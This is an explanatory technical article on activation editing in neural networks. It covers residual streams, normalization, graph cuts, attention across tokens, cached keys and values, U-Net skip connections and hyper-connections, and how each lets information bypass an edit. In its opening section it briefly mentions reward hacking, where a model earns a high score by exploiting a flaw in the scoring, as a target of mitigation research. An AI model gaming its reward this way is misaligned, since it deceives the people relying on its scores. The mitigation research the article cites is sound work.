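# Choosing where to edit a neural network's activations so that the edit cannot be bypassed

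## Activations, paths and the ways an edit can fail

Activation editing means changing the intermediate values a neural network computes as it processes an input, without changing its learned parameters. Researchers also call it activation steering, activation engineering or intervention. It is part of a wider field called representation engineering, which also includes some changes to the parameters. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys this field.

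Researchers edit activations to test what a network uses, to remove information, or to steer a model's behaviour. In a test, they change one internal quantity and check whether the answer changes. If it does, that is better evidence that the network uses the quantity than merely finding it there. Removing information can, for instance, stop a system for screening job applications from using an applicant's gender. Steering can push a language model towards truthful answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies edits to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Steering is appealing partly because it usually needs less data than retraining a model and takes little extra computation, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026)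 points out.

All of these uses depend on where the edit goes. A modern network has many routes from input to output, and an edit on one route leaves the others unchanged.

### Layers, tokens and the output head

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers (a vector) x, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function f:

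y_i = f(Σ_j w_ij x_j + b_i)

The weights w and constants b come from training and stay fixed afterwards. The values y are the activations, which the network computes anew for each input and passes to the next layer as its x. A common choice of f is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a nonlinear f, a stack of layers would amount to a single linear map.

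Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector. They then keep one vector per token position at every depth. A "site" is the location of an activation, given by its layer, component and position.

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. Each of its heads assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, then takes a weighted sum of what those positions hold. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them, works on each position separately. After the last block, a matrix called the output head turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities.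 An image classifier ends in much the same way, with one score per class, and its positions are places in the picture.

### The residual stream

In most current networks a block does not replace the vector it receives. It computes a change and adds it:

r_i = r_(i-1) + f_i(r_(i-1))

Here r_(i-1) is the vector that enters block i, and f_i is what the block computes from it. The plain r_(i-1) on the right-hand side is the skip connection, which carries that vector past the block unchanged.

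Networks use skip connections because very deep networks were hard to train without them. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared image classifiers with 18 and 34 layers. Without skip connections, the 34-layer network had a higher error rate (28.54% against 27.94%) and also fitted its own training data less well. In principle it could have copied the 18-layer network and let the extra layers pass their input along unchanged, but training failed to find that solution. Skip connections make it easy to learn, because a block only has to output zero to leave its input unchanged. With them, the 34-layer network had 25.03% error, against 27.88% for the 18-layer one.

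A few months later the same group worked out why. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) they unrolled the update into a sum:

r_L = r_0 + f_1(r_0) + f_2(r_1) + … + f_L(r_(L-1))

The final vector is the original input plus everything the blocks have added. The gradient, which determines how each weight changes during training, is also a sum, and part of it travels back to every block without passing through any weights. When He and colleagues halved the signal on every skip connection of a 110-layer network, the error rose from 6.61% to 12.35% in the better of two variants, and the other failed to train properly.

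In a transformer this running sum is called the residual stream, and each block adds to it twice, once from attention and once from the MLP. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that sublayers "read" from by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to by adding a vector. Whatever one sublayer writes persists until another cancels it, so block 40 can read what block 3 wrote even if nothing in between acted on it. This makes transformers awkward to edit, although the same property makes them trainable.

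The updates to the stream are additive, but the effects of an edit are not. If a researcher adds a vector v to the stream at block 5, the skip connections carry v forward, but every later block now receives a different input and computes a different f_i. The stream at a later layer is therefore not the old stream plus v, or even the old stream plus a simple function of v. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes this point in response to the common habit of speaking as if the effects simply added up.

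### Normalization

Normalization layers are one source of that nonlinearity. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm to stabilize and shorten training. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, left out the mean subtraction and got similar results with 7% to 64% less running time. Their version, RMSNorm, has the formula

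RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x_1² + … + x_n²)/n)

where g is the vector of learned gains and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

Modern transformers apply this step to the input of each sublayer (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The sublayer works on a rescaled copy of the stream, and the stream itself is not rescaled.

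The length of an edit therefore matters only relative to the length of the stream vector. Doubling the whole vector also doubles its RMS, so the normalized output stays the same. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to a stream vector of length 10 turns it by about 27 degrees, but the same addition turns a stream vector of length 100 by only about 3 degrees. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes the constraint geometrically. The output of RMSNorm always lies on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the gains, so an edit to the stream can only move the output along that surface.

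### Three kinds of edit

Write h for the activation at the chosen site and v for a direction that stands for some concept.

The most popular edit is addition:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and v is the steering vector. A common way to find v is to run the network on two groups of contrasting examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Addition shifts every input by the same amount, even inputs that don't need it, so some researchers make it conditional. If v has length one, p = v·h is the amount of v already present. A cap at a threshold τ is h ← h − max(0, p − τ)v, which lowers p to τ when p is higher and otherwise does nothing. A floor is h ← h + max(0, τ − p)v, which raises p to τ when p is lower. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* uses all three operations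 at layer 35, on every token of the model's written reasoning.

Adding a vector to an activation may change the output without putting the network into the state that normally produces that output. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports that the effective steering vectors in two language models were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change between the two activations being compared. Steering at the natural size did very little. Such an edit may bias the later computation towards an answer without supplying a value that the later layers use in the ordinary way.

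Replacement overwrites the activation with the value that the same site had on another input:

h ← h′

Copying an activation from one run of a model into another is usually called activation patching. For example, if copying one activation from a run on "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Prado is in" switches the answer from Madrid to Paris, this suggests that the site is enough to carry the information about the city. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. Denoising patches from a clean prompt into a corrupted one, to test which activations suffice to restore a behaviour. Noising patches from a corrupted prompt into a clean one, to test which activations the behaviour needs.

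Zero can be a meaningful value, so setting h to zero isn't necessarily a more neutral replacement. The CS 221M lecture slides *interventions* show this with a tiny hand-built network that outputs the larger of two numbers. For inputs 3 and 5, one unit holds the difference 5 − 3 = 2, and a nonzero value there shuts off the smaller input. Setting that unit to zero lets both inputs through, so the network returns 8 instead of 5. A value from another real input at least stays within the unit's normal range.

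Projection removes the part of h that lies along v:

h ← h − ((h·v)/(v·v)) v

With v = (1, 0), projection maps the activations (3, 4) and (−2, 4) to the same point, (0, 4). Adding the same vector to both would keep them 5 apart. Projection erases the difference between inputs along v, so it is the natural tool for removing information. To remove several directions at once, one multiplies h by a matrix that sends all of them to zero.

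The formula doesn't specify where to edit. Wehner and colleagues found methods that edit a single layer and others that edit every layer. Some methods act on every token the model generates, while others act only on the last token of the prompt, in the hope that the effect will spread from there.

### Probes and linear erasure

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a concept, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute w·h + b and compare the result with a threshold. An accurate probe shows that the information is present and easy to read at that site, though the network may not use it. Probes can also help remove a concept from the activations. In iterative nullspace projection, which CS 221M teaches as a standard method, one trains a probe, projects out the direction it relies on, and repeats with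 a new probe on what is left. The repetition is necessary because the second probe often finds a direction that the first did not use.

That process ends in linear erasure, where no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are enough because, under any convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If the means coincide, a constant guess therefore does at least as well. The LEACE method reaches this state with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. It rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, finds the part of each activation that correlates with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that projecting out the difference between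 two class means is equivalent to LEACE when the data already have zero mean and equal variance in all directions. Otherwise, projection still equalizes the means but generally moves the activations further than necessary.

### Four ways an edit fails

An edit can change the activations at its own site exactly as its formula specifies and still fail, for four distinct reasons. Fixing one of these problems often does not fix another. For example, erasing information completely at one site leaves a second copy elsewhere intact, and editing every route the information can take still lets some of it through if the erasure is incomplete.

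The simplest failure is a bypass, a path from input to output that avoids the edited site. Suppose block 5 writes the country that a sentence is about into the residual stream, and a researcher removes the country from the output of block 12's MLP. The skip connection still carries what block 5 wrote past block 12, and block 20 reads it as before. Attention creates similar paths through other token positions. To prevent bypasses, the researcher can edit a cut, which is a set of sites that every path crosses.

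Even if every path crosses the edited site, the information may survive the edit. It may lie along a second direction that the projection left unchanged, or it may be encoded nonlinearly, so that no linear classifier can detect it. For example, after erasure, all class A activations might sit near 0 on some axis, while half of class B sits at −2 and half at +2. Both means are 0, so linear erasure is complete. But two ReLU units can separate the classes by computing the distance from 0, and an MLP sublayer contains thousands of such units. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore tests erased representations with both linear and nonlinear classifiers.

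Later layers can also dilute or partly cancel a change that was complete when it was made. A vector v of length 5 added at an early block may be half as long as the residual stream at that point, but only a twentieth as long after thirty more blocks have added their outputs. If a later component writes −0.8 times the stream's value along v, it cancels four fifths of the addition. Removals can also be partly undone through self-repair, in which other components make up some of the loss.

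The last failure can occur only while the network is still being trained. If a developer projects out v after block 10 and keeps training with the projection in place, on a task where the missing concept is useful, gradients still reach blocks 1 to 10 through every direction the projection doesn't remove, as the derivation in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows. Those blocks can then learn to write the concept along another direction w, which the projection leaves unchanged.

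## Finding the points that every path crosses

Bypasses are the easiest of these failures to rule out in advance, because a researcher can find them in the network's code without running it.

The researcher first draws the computation as a graph. Each activation is a node, and an arrow runs from one activation to another if the network uses the first to compute the second. For a candidate site, the researcher lists everything that reads it, and then everything that reads a value from earlier in the computation. A component that reads an earlier value is part of a bypass if its result can reach the output without passing through the site. To check the whole graph at once, the researcher deletes the site and follows the arrows forward from the input. Any path that still reaches the output bypasses the edit.

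A cut is a set of sites whose deletion leaves no path from input to output. The input and the output are each trivially a cut. In a plain chain of layers, every complete layer is also a cut. In a residual network, the stream between two blocks is a cut as long as the edit covers every position and no other connection bypasses it.

### What a cut guarantees

Let S be the complete state at a cut, Y the output and C a concept such as the country a sentence is about. The weights are fixed, so Y depends on the input only through S. If S has the same distribution for every value of C, then Y does too. No later layer can recover the concept by any computation, because nothing it receives depends on the concept. Information theory states this more generally as the data processing inequality:

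I(Y; C) ≤ I(S; C)

Here I is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much information one quantity contains about another. If the state at the cut contains no information about C, the right-hand side is zero, so the output contains none either.

Overwriting S with a constant always meets this condition, but it destroys everything else in the state. Linear erasure preserves more of the state but guarantees less, because the distributions can still differ. In the earlier example, with class A at 0 and class B split between −2 and +2, the axis still carries one bit about the class after linear erasure if the classes are equally common. Trained models may well contain nonlinear codes. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) mention that the days of the week appear to be encoded nonlinearly.

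The full condition is also hard to meet without side effects. Someone's profession usually gives some information about their gender, so removing all information about gender from a state means removing some information about profession.

An edit at a cut can also leave information behind because the tool used to make the edit doesn't capture everything in the activation. The forum post *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* describes experiments on the stream entering each layer of GPT-2 small, which it calls a bottleneck for all prior information. The experiments switched off single features found by sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. On a prompt about the programming language Lisp, the model gave a closing parenthesis a probability of 42.2%. Switching off one feature related to parentheses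 in each of layers 3 to 7 brought this to about zero, while switching off one arbitrary feature in each of the same layers lowered it by only 3.0 points. However, the code subtracts only the chosen feature's contribution. Whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in the stream, and any trace of the concept there passes through the cut.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network whose stream is a single number. It starts at r0 = 1. Block 1 adds f1(r) = 2r and block 2 adds f2(r) = r:

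r1 = r0 + f1(r0) = 1 + 2 = 3

r2 = r1 + f2(r1) = 3 + 3 = 6

Zeroing the output of f1 leaves r1 = 1, so the final value is 1 + 1 = 2. The first skip connection carries r0 past the edit, and block 2 then doubles it. Zeroing r1 instead makes the final value 0, because block 2 and the second skip connection receive only r1.

Now suppose the network also adds r0 directly to the final output. The site r1 is no longer a cut, and zeroing it leaves 1.

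| Edit | Output r2 | Output if r0 is also added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 |
| Zero the output of f1 | 2 | 3 |
| Zero r1 | 0 | 1 |

To restore the cut, the edit has to cover both r1 and the extra connection. U-Nets and networks with several parallel streams contain many such connections.

The two-block network without the extra connection has four paths, since the signal can go through or around each block. Multiplying out (1 + f2)(1 + f1) gives their contributions as 1, 2, 1 and 2, which add up to 6. Zeroing the output of f1 removes the two paths that go through it, which together contribute 4.

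A network with n residual sublayers has 2^n paths. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks and therefore 24 sublayers, which gives 2^24, or 16,777,216 paths, not counting the different ways attention can move information between tokens. Half of these paths avoid any particular sublayer, but all of them cross the residual stream between any two blocks.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) introduced this way of counting in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* to explain why residual image classifiers still work after blocks are deleted. They deleted single blocks from a trained network with 54 of them. Deleting a block that downsamples had a modest effect, and deleting any other block had no noticeable effect. Deleting any layer of VGG, a network without skip connections, reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting 10 blocks from the residual network left 2^44 of the original 2^54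 paths, or about one in a thousand, yet the error rate was only around 20%.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, correctly objected that the sum over paths is exact only if the blocks are linear. If f2(r) were max(0, r − 2), for example, then f2(3) would be 1 but f2(1) + f2(2) would be 0, so one could not divide block 2's output between the paths that carry 1 and 2. But the paths exist even when their contributions don't add up, and a cut depends only on which paths exist.

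The number of paths through a component also doesn't indicate how much the network needs it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a 48-layer language model on the task of working out which of several people receives a gift. They could remove about half the layers with little loss of accuracy if they chose them well, but layers 0 and 39 were indispensable, even though half of all paths bypass each of them. They call layer 39 a bottleneck, and it behaves like one on this task, but it is not a cut because the skip connection carries the rest of the stream past it.

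### Edits that miss the stream

The most common mistake in trying to change the stream is to edit a sublayer's output before the addition. As the scalar example shows, this changes only what that sublayer contributes. If the aim is to remove a concept from everything that later layers receive, the edit belongs after the addition.

Normalization creates a similar problem. Editing a sublayer's normalized copy of the residual stream changes only that sublayer's input, because the next sublayer makes its own copy from the unedited stream.

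Sometimes a researcher wants exactly that. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso needed to change the input of one Mamba layer without disturbing the others, and writing to the stream directly would have altered every later value. They therefore cloned the stream vector first and edited the clone. To replace only what layer i had contributed to the input of layer j, they computed

new input_j = input_j − output_i + output_i from another prompt

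Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a related method in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, subtracting one layer's contribution from a later layer's input and recomputing only the later layer. Both methods measure how much one layer depends on another, but they don't remove the information from the network, because every other component that reads it still receives it.

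The residual stream is the better target for removal because so many connections pass through it. In a residual network, each layer's input contains the outputs of all earlier layers, so every layer is connected to every later one. Halfway through a 48-layer model, 25 sources (the embedding and the first 24 layers) feed 25 destinations (the other 24 layers and the output). All 625 connections between them pass through a single vector per token.

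The exact spot within a block matters too. In the models Zhang and colleagues describe, the MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it:

ĥ = h + attention(h)

h′ = ĥ + MLP(ĥ)

Here ĥ is a cut, provided the edit covers all positions. Other transformers run the two sublayers in parallel, the form in which Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, write their equations:

h′ = h + attention(h) + MLP(h)

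In the parallel version, the MLP reads h directly instead of ĥ = h + attention(h). Suppose h = 1, attention doubles its input and the MLP copies its input. The sequential version outputs 6, and zeroing ĥ reduces that to 0. The parallel version outputs 4, and zeroing the partial sum h + attention(h) still leaves the MLP's output of 1. The stream after both additions is a safe place to edit in either version.

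In convolutional networks, a residual branch often contains two convolutions with normalization and ReLUs between them. Code that attaches an edit to "the fifth convolution" may well place it inside such a branch, where the skip connection bypasses it. In blocks that shrink the picture, the skip connection applies a small transformation instead of copying its input, but it still bypasses the branch. The edit belongs after the point where the branch and the skip connection join, and it has to cover the whole picture, because editing one region leaves the same information intact in the others.

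### One token is not enough

Attention creates the same problem in transformers that process text. Each attention head compares the current token's query vector with the key vector of every token it can attend to, then uses the resulting weights to sum those tokens' value vectors. If a researcher edits the residual stream at one token, the next attention sublayer can copy the missing information from another token.

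The cut at a given depth is therefore the stream at all positions. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive from the transformer's equations that, at any layer, the stream vectors at positions 1 to t together determine the probabilities for token t + 1. They also checked this on two small models by copying the stream from the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" into a run on "What language is spoken in France?" At every layer, the output probabilities matched those of the first prompt exactly. The check used only one pair of prompts, but the result follows from the architecture, so the check mainly confirms that the code matches the equations.

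In many transformers, information about a token's position does not have to travel through the residual stream. These models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text. Every attention sublayer applies this rotation using the position number directly. If a researcher erased the length of the prompt from the stream at layer 10, the later layers would still have another source for it.

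Smaller cuts exist at the two ends of the network. Information that only one token carries has to pass through that token's stream before the first attention sublayer, so editing that position is enough there. After the last attention sublayer, only the final token's stream affects the next prediction. Between these points, the architecture does not guarantee that editing a single position is enough, and experiments show that the important position changes with depth.

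In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied language models whose weights they had altered to replace one fact with another, such as the name of the US president. The altered models gave the new answer to a plain question but often returned to the old one when the prompt began with text that mentioned it. After an edit with one such method, AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to every plain question in one test set, but gave the old answer to 72.53% of the questions that followed an encyclopedia summary of the old answer. This figure overstates how often the old answer returns in general, because the test set includes only prompts that had already brought it back after an edit by at least one of three methods.

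To locate the cause, researchers copied the residual stream from a run with the misleading text into a run without it, one token and one layer at a time. Copying at the last token of the subject ("States" in "The President of the United States is") affected the answer mainly in the early layers. Copying at the last token of the prompt affected it mainly in the later layers, where it made the old answer more likely than the new one. Particular attention heads in the later layers supplied the old answer to the last token. Zeroing these heads in a Llama model altered with another method, ROME, cut the old answer's probability from 57.17% to 35.58%, which was still higher than the new answer's 20.71%.

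Variengien and Winsor found that the effect of a single-token edit depends on its depth. Each of their prompts contained a story and a question about it. They replaced the stream at the last token of one prompt with the stream at the last token of another and recorded the model's answer. In Pythia-2.8b, replacement before layer 13 had no effect, because later attention sublayers could still collect the original question and story from the other tokens. After layer 27, replacement made the model give the other prompt's answer. At layers 15 and 16, the last token held the question but the story was still at the earlier tokens, so the model answered the other prompt's question using the original story. For example, if that question asked for the city and the original story was about Bob in Paris, the model answered "Paris". They saw a similar pattern in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and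 task they tried.

Another example is LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which turns a picture into a series of image tokens. Its language model processes these together with the words of the prompt. Rajaram and colleagues zeroed the stream at all image tokens at one layer and asked the model to describe the picture. Doing this in the early layers severely damaged the descriptions, but after layer 12 it had a negligible effect. The researchers concluded that by then the text tokens had already picked up the information they needed.

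The measurement does not fully establish that conclusion, because Rajaram and colleagues scored only the coherence of the descriptions, using another language model as the judge. A fluent description of the wrong picture could score well. A second experiment supports their conclusion. They steered the image tokens from one kind of object towards another, which could make the model describe a farm with hay bales as a picnic with pizza. The steering also worked better in the early layers than in the later ones.

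Probes on the image tokens identified the object in the picture well throughout the model, but in the later layers the model apparently made little use of that information at those positions. A researcher who chose the site by probe accuracy alone could easily edit the image tokens too late in the model for the edit to have much effect.

Architectures without attention need the same analysis, but information takes different paths between their tokens. Mamba moves information through a short convolution over neighbouring positions and through a recurrent state, a running memory that it updates at each token. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that the convolution in layer 39 shifts information about names one position forward. After the convolution in that layer, an edit at the name's own position would be one token too early.

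### Cached values and generated text

An edit at the right layer can still be bypassed if it is switched on too late. *Curved Inference* (2025) explains that a language model generating text keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache and computes only the new token at each step. If a researcher switches on an edit after the model has processed a 500-token prompt, the edit changes the new token's stream, but the new token still attends to 500 unedited entries in every block. Blocks after the edited site can use those entries to recover whatever the edit removed.

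Zhang and colleagues showed that a layer's processing of the prompt can affect the answer through the cache alone. They skipped a layer while the model processed the prompt, then restored it while the model generated the answer. The later layers still behaved differently during generation, most of all when the skipped layer was in the middle of the network.

The remedy is to switch the edit on before the model processes the prompt and keep it on for every new token. If the edit is applied to the stream entering block 10, blocks 10 and later compute their keys and values from the edited stream. The cache entries of blocks 1 to 9 still come from the unedited stream, but this is harmless because they can affect the answer only through the new token's stream, which is edited as it enters block 10.

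*Knowledge Packs* (2026) notes that the serving systems vLLM and SGLang reuse cached keys and values when several requests begin with the same text. An edited run could therefore pick up entries from an unedited one unless the system keeps their caches separate.

A researcher who suspects that the cache lets information bypass an edit can turn it off and reprocess the whole text for each new token. Qasim and colleagues did this with six models. Each produced the same 30 tokens as it did with the cache, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. Rebuilding the cache with custom code is riskier. In Gemma 3 4B, 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, and their keys depend on the position within that window. When Qasim and colleagues recomputed the keys and values from the residual stream without allowing for this, the model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of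 everyday reasoning, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the score expected from guessing.

Some steering methods edit the cache deliberately. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the keys and values at one prompt token, once in each layer, and later tokens attend to the result. This avoids repeating the edit at every step, which can amplify its effect as generation proceeds. *Knowledge Packs* changes only the values, because rotary embeddings make adding vectors to the keys destructive. Both methods can steer a model, but editing the cache at one token does not create a cut, because it doesn't directly change the other tokens' entries or the residual stream of the token being computed.

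Information can also re-enter the network through generated text, because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. If an edit acts only on the prompt, the model processes new tokens without it. If an edit removes most of the information about a city but the model still writes "Paris", the input to the next step contains the name. The same happens if the model wrote the name before the researcher switched the edit on, or if a user types it later.

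An edit that acts on every token, both prompt and generated, at least makes the generated text pass through the edited site again. If the edit also removes the concept completely and the prompt is the concept's only source, the first generated token cannot reveal it. The second token depends only on the edited prompt and that first token, so it cannot reveal the concept either, and the same is true of every later token.

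## Networks with connections around the main path

In a standard transformer, editing the residual stream between two blocks at every position leaves no path around the edit. Some networks have extra connections that bypass this kind of edit, so the obvious place to edit is not a cut. Image generators built on a U-Net send early activations directly to late layers. Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. Attention residuals let each layer read the stored outputs of earlier layers separately.

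### The U-Net and its long skip connections

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise, x_T, and removing the noise in many small steps. At each step t, a network estimates the noise ε in the current picture x_t, and the code around the network, called the sampler, uses that estimate to compute a slightly cleaner picture, x_(t-1). The last step produces the finished picture, x_0.

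Many diffusion models use a U-Net. Its first half, the encoder, shrinks the picture in stages and stores more numbers (channels) for each remaining position. Its second half, the decoder, enlarges the result. The smallest grid, in the middle, is the bottleneck. Shrinking loses fine detail, so a long skip connection runs from each encoder stage to the decoder stage of the same size. The decoder places the encoder's activations beside its own and passes both to its next layer, whereas a residual block would add them together.

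The skip connections carry far more numbers than the bottleneck. *CASL* (2026) describes a U-Net for 256 by 256 pixel images of faces, with six grid sizes, 128 channels at the largest size and 512 at the smallest. If each stage halves the width and height, the bottleneck is an 8 by 8 grid with 32,768 numbers. A single skip connection at full size carries about 8.4 million.

The long skip connections run from the encoder to the decoder, bypassing the bottleneck. Everything in the bottleneck has therefore come down through the encoder, and an edit there can remove a concept from the bottleneck completely. But the decoder can still get that concept from the skip connections.

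At the bottleneck, the smallest cut therefore consists of the bottleneck activation and the activations on all the long skip connections. The cut gets smaller later in the decoder, because each merge joins one of these connections to the main path. A U-Net with three long skip connections has a cut of four activations at the bottleneck, three after the first merge, two after the second and one after the last. A researcher who wants to edit a single site can use the activation after the last merge, but it is close to the output pixels, so a concept such as a person's age is probably harder to isolate there than in the bottleneck.

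### Steering through the bottleneck

Even so, the bottleneck is the most popular place to edit a diffusion model. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, named its activations "h-space" and showed that researchers could use them to change a picture's content without retraining the model. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, list the properties that make this convenient: a direction that adds a smile to one face also adds one to others, a longer vector gives a stronger effect, and adding several directions at once changes several attributes.

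None of these edits requires a cut. To add a smile, the researcher needs a site that strongly influences the output, and it does little harm if some information about the original face also arrives by another route. Removing information does require a cut, because the information can still reach the output through any route left open.

Kwon and colleagues edit h-space with a method they call the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp:

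x_(t-1) = √α_(t-1) · P_t(ε(x_t | h̃_t)) + D_t(ε(x_t | h_t))

Here h_t is the original bottleneck activation and h̃_t = h_t + Δh_t is the edited one. The number α_t is close to 0 when the picture is almost pure noise and close to 1 when it is almost finished. The two terms are

P_t(ε) = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε) / √α_t

D_t(ε) = √(1 − α_(t-1) − σ_t²) · ε

P_t is the model's current prediction of the finished picture, and D_t adds back the right amount of noise for the next step. The number σ_t sets how much fresh random noise the sampler adds and is zero in a deterministic sampler.

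Asyrp uses the edited activation only in P_t because using it in D_t as well would cancel much of the edit's effect. P_t contains the noise estimate ε with a minus sign, and D_t contains it with a plus sign. Suppose the edit changes ε by Δε in a deterministic step with α_t = 0.50 and α_(t-1) = 0.52. The P_t term changes by −0.721Δε and the D_t term by +0.693Δε. Editing both leaves only −0.028Δε, about one twenty-fifth of the effect of editing P_t alone.

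Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, accordingly recall that editing both terms had made a negligible difference to the picture. Haas and colleagues edited both terms and still got the intended changes. They agree that Asyrp makes an edit stronger, but Asyrp runs the network twice per step, once with the edit and once without. Their sampler may explain part of the disagreement. They mostly used one that adds fresh noise (σ_t > 0), which shrinks D_t, so less of the edit cancels. In the example above, −0.055Δε would remain, about twice as much as in the deterministic case.

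Asyrp also applies the edit during only part of the process. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) describes Asyrp's three intervals: the edit is active from step T down to a chosen step t_edit, ordinary denoising follows, and near the end the sampler adds some random noise. Editing only the early steps works for steering because those steps settle the overall content of the picture. But after t_edit the network recomputes the bottleneck from x_t without the edit, so when the goal is to remove a concept, any trace of it still in x_t can influence the remaining steps.

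### What gets around the bottleneck

Two experiments show that h-space does not fully determine the picture. Haas and colleagues generated two pictures and swapped their bottleneck activations at every step, keeping the initial noise and all later random noise the same. The swap exchanged high-level content such as the person's gender, but not the backgrounds. Jeong and colleagues used Asyrp to replace one picture's bottleneck activations with another's. The result contained the person from the second picture with the colours and background of the first.

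Jeong and colleagues suggest that the remaining features came from other parts of the network, such as the skip connections. That is plausible, but neither experiment isolates the skip connections, because the sampler has a bypass of its own. Putting P_t and D_t into the update gives

x_(t-1) = √(α_(t-1)/α_t) · x_t + (a multiple of ε)

The first part takes x_t to the next step without passing it through the network. In the example with α_t = 0.50, it multiplies x_t by 1.02. The old background could have travelled this way even if the decoder had received nothing from the skip connections. The experiment by Jeong and colleagues had another route, because Asyrp computes D_t from the original bottleneck. To measure the skip connections separately, a researcher could swap them along with the bottleneck and see how much more of the picture changes.

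Editing the U-Net's bottleneck and every skip connection controls the noise estimate at that step, but x_t still reaches x_(t-1) through the direct path, so a cut of the U-Net is not a cut of the whole generation process. The cut between two steps is the complete picture x_t. This matters most when a researcher edits a real photograph, because the usual method first runs a deterministic sampler backwards to find a starting noise x_T from which the model can rebuild the photograph. That x_T already contains what the edit is supposed to remove.

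Jeong and colleagues found evidence that the bottleneck and the skip connections depend on each other. Across many pictures, the length of the bottleneck activation correlated with the length of the activation on the skip connection that the decoder merges with it. The correlation was mostly above 0.3 and was strongest in the early, noisy steps. It was about zero when they paired the bottleneck of one picture with the skip connection of another. Replacing the bottleneck activation outright with a new one also distorted the pictures badly. Scaling the new activation to the length of the old one and blending the two caused fewer faults. An edit to the bottleneck alone can thus give the decoder two inputs that don't match, and the resulting damage to the picture may hide whether the edit removed the concept.

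*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the bottleneck holds the content and the skip connections hold the style, as these results could suggest. In h-space, pictures by different artists formed well-separated clusters at all four noise levels shown. The clusters show only that style can be read from h-space, and the decoder may take most of its style from elsewhere. Still, someone who wants to remove an artist's style from a model can't assume that editing either the bottleneck or the skip connections alone is enough.

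### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections keep several residual streams per token and mix them at every sublayer. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, write the update as

X_(l+1) = H_res X_l + H_post f_l(H_pre X_l)

The matrix X_l has one row for each stream. H_pre combines the rows into the single vector that sublayer f_l takes as input, H_post distributes the sublayer's output over the streams, and H_res mixes the streams. In the manifold-constrained variant (mHC), the entries of H_res are nonnegative and every row and column sums to 1. This prevents repeated mixing from amplifying the signal across many layers.

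Editing the vector H_pre X_l changes what one sublayer reads, but H_res carries the unedited streams past that sublayer, and the next sublayer computes its own combination from them. The site is still tempting because there is only one such vector per token, and it looks just like the input of an ordinary transformer layer.

Editing one stream fails too, because the concept remains in the other streams and H_res mixes it back into the edited one. Suppose two streams each contain 4 units of a concept, and H_res keeps three quarters of each stream and takes the remaining quarter from the other. A researcher sets the first stream to zero. If the next sublayer reads the average, it receives 2 instead of 4. If we ignore what the sublayers add, the streams contain 1 and 3 after the mixing, and 1.5 and 2.5 after another round.

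The cut is therefore the whole of X_l, which includes all streams at the same depth and at every token position. Projecting the direction v out of each stream stops the mixing from bringing it back, because H_res and H_pre only form weighted sums of the streams, and a weighted sum of vectors with no component along v has none either. A later sublayer could still write v again if the state contains the concept in another form.

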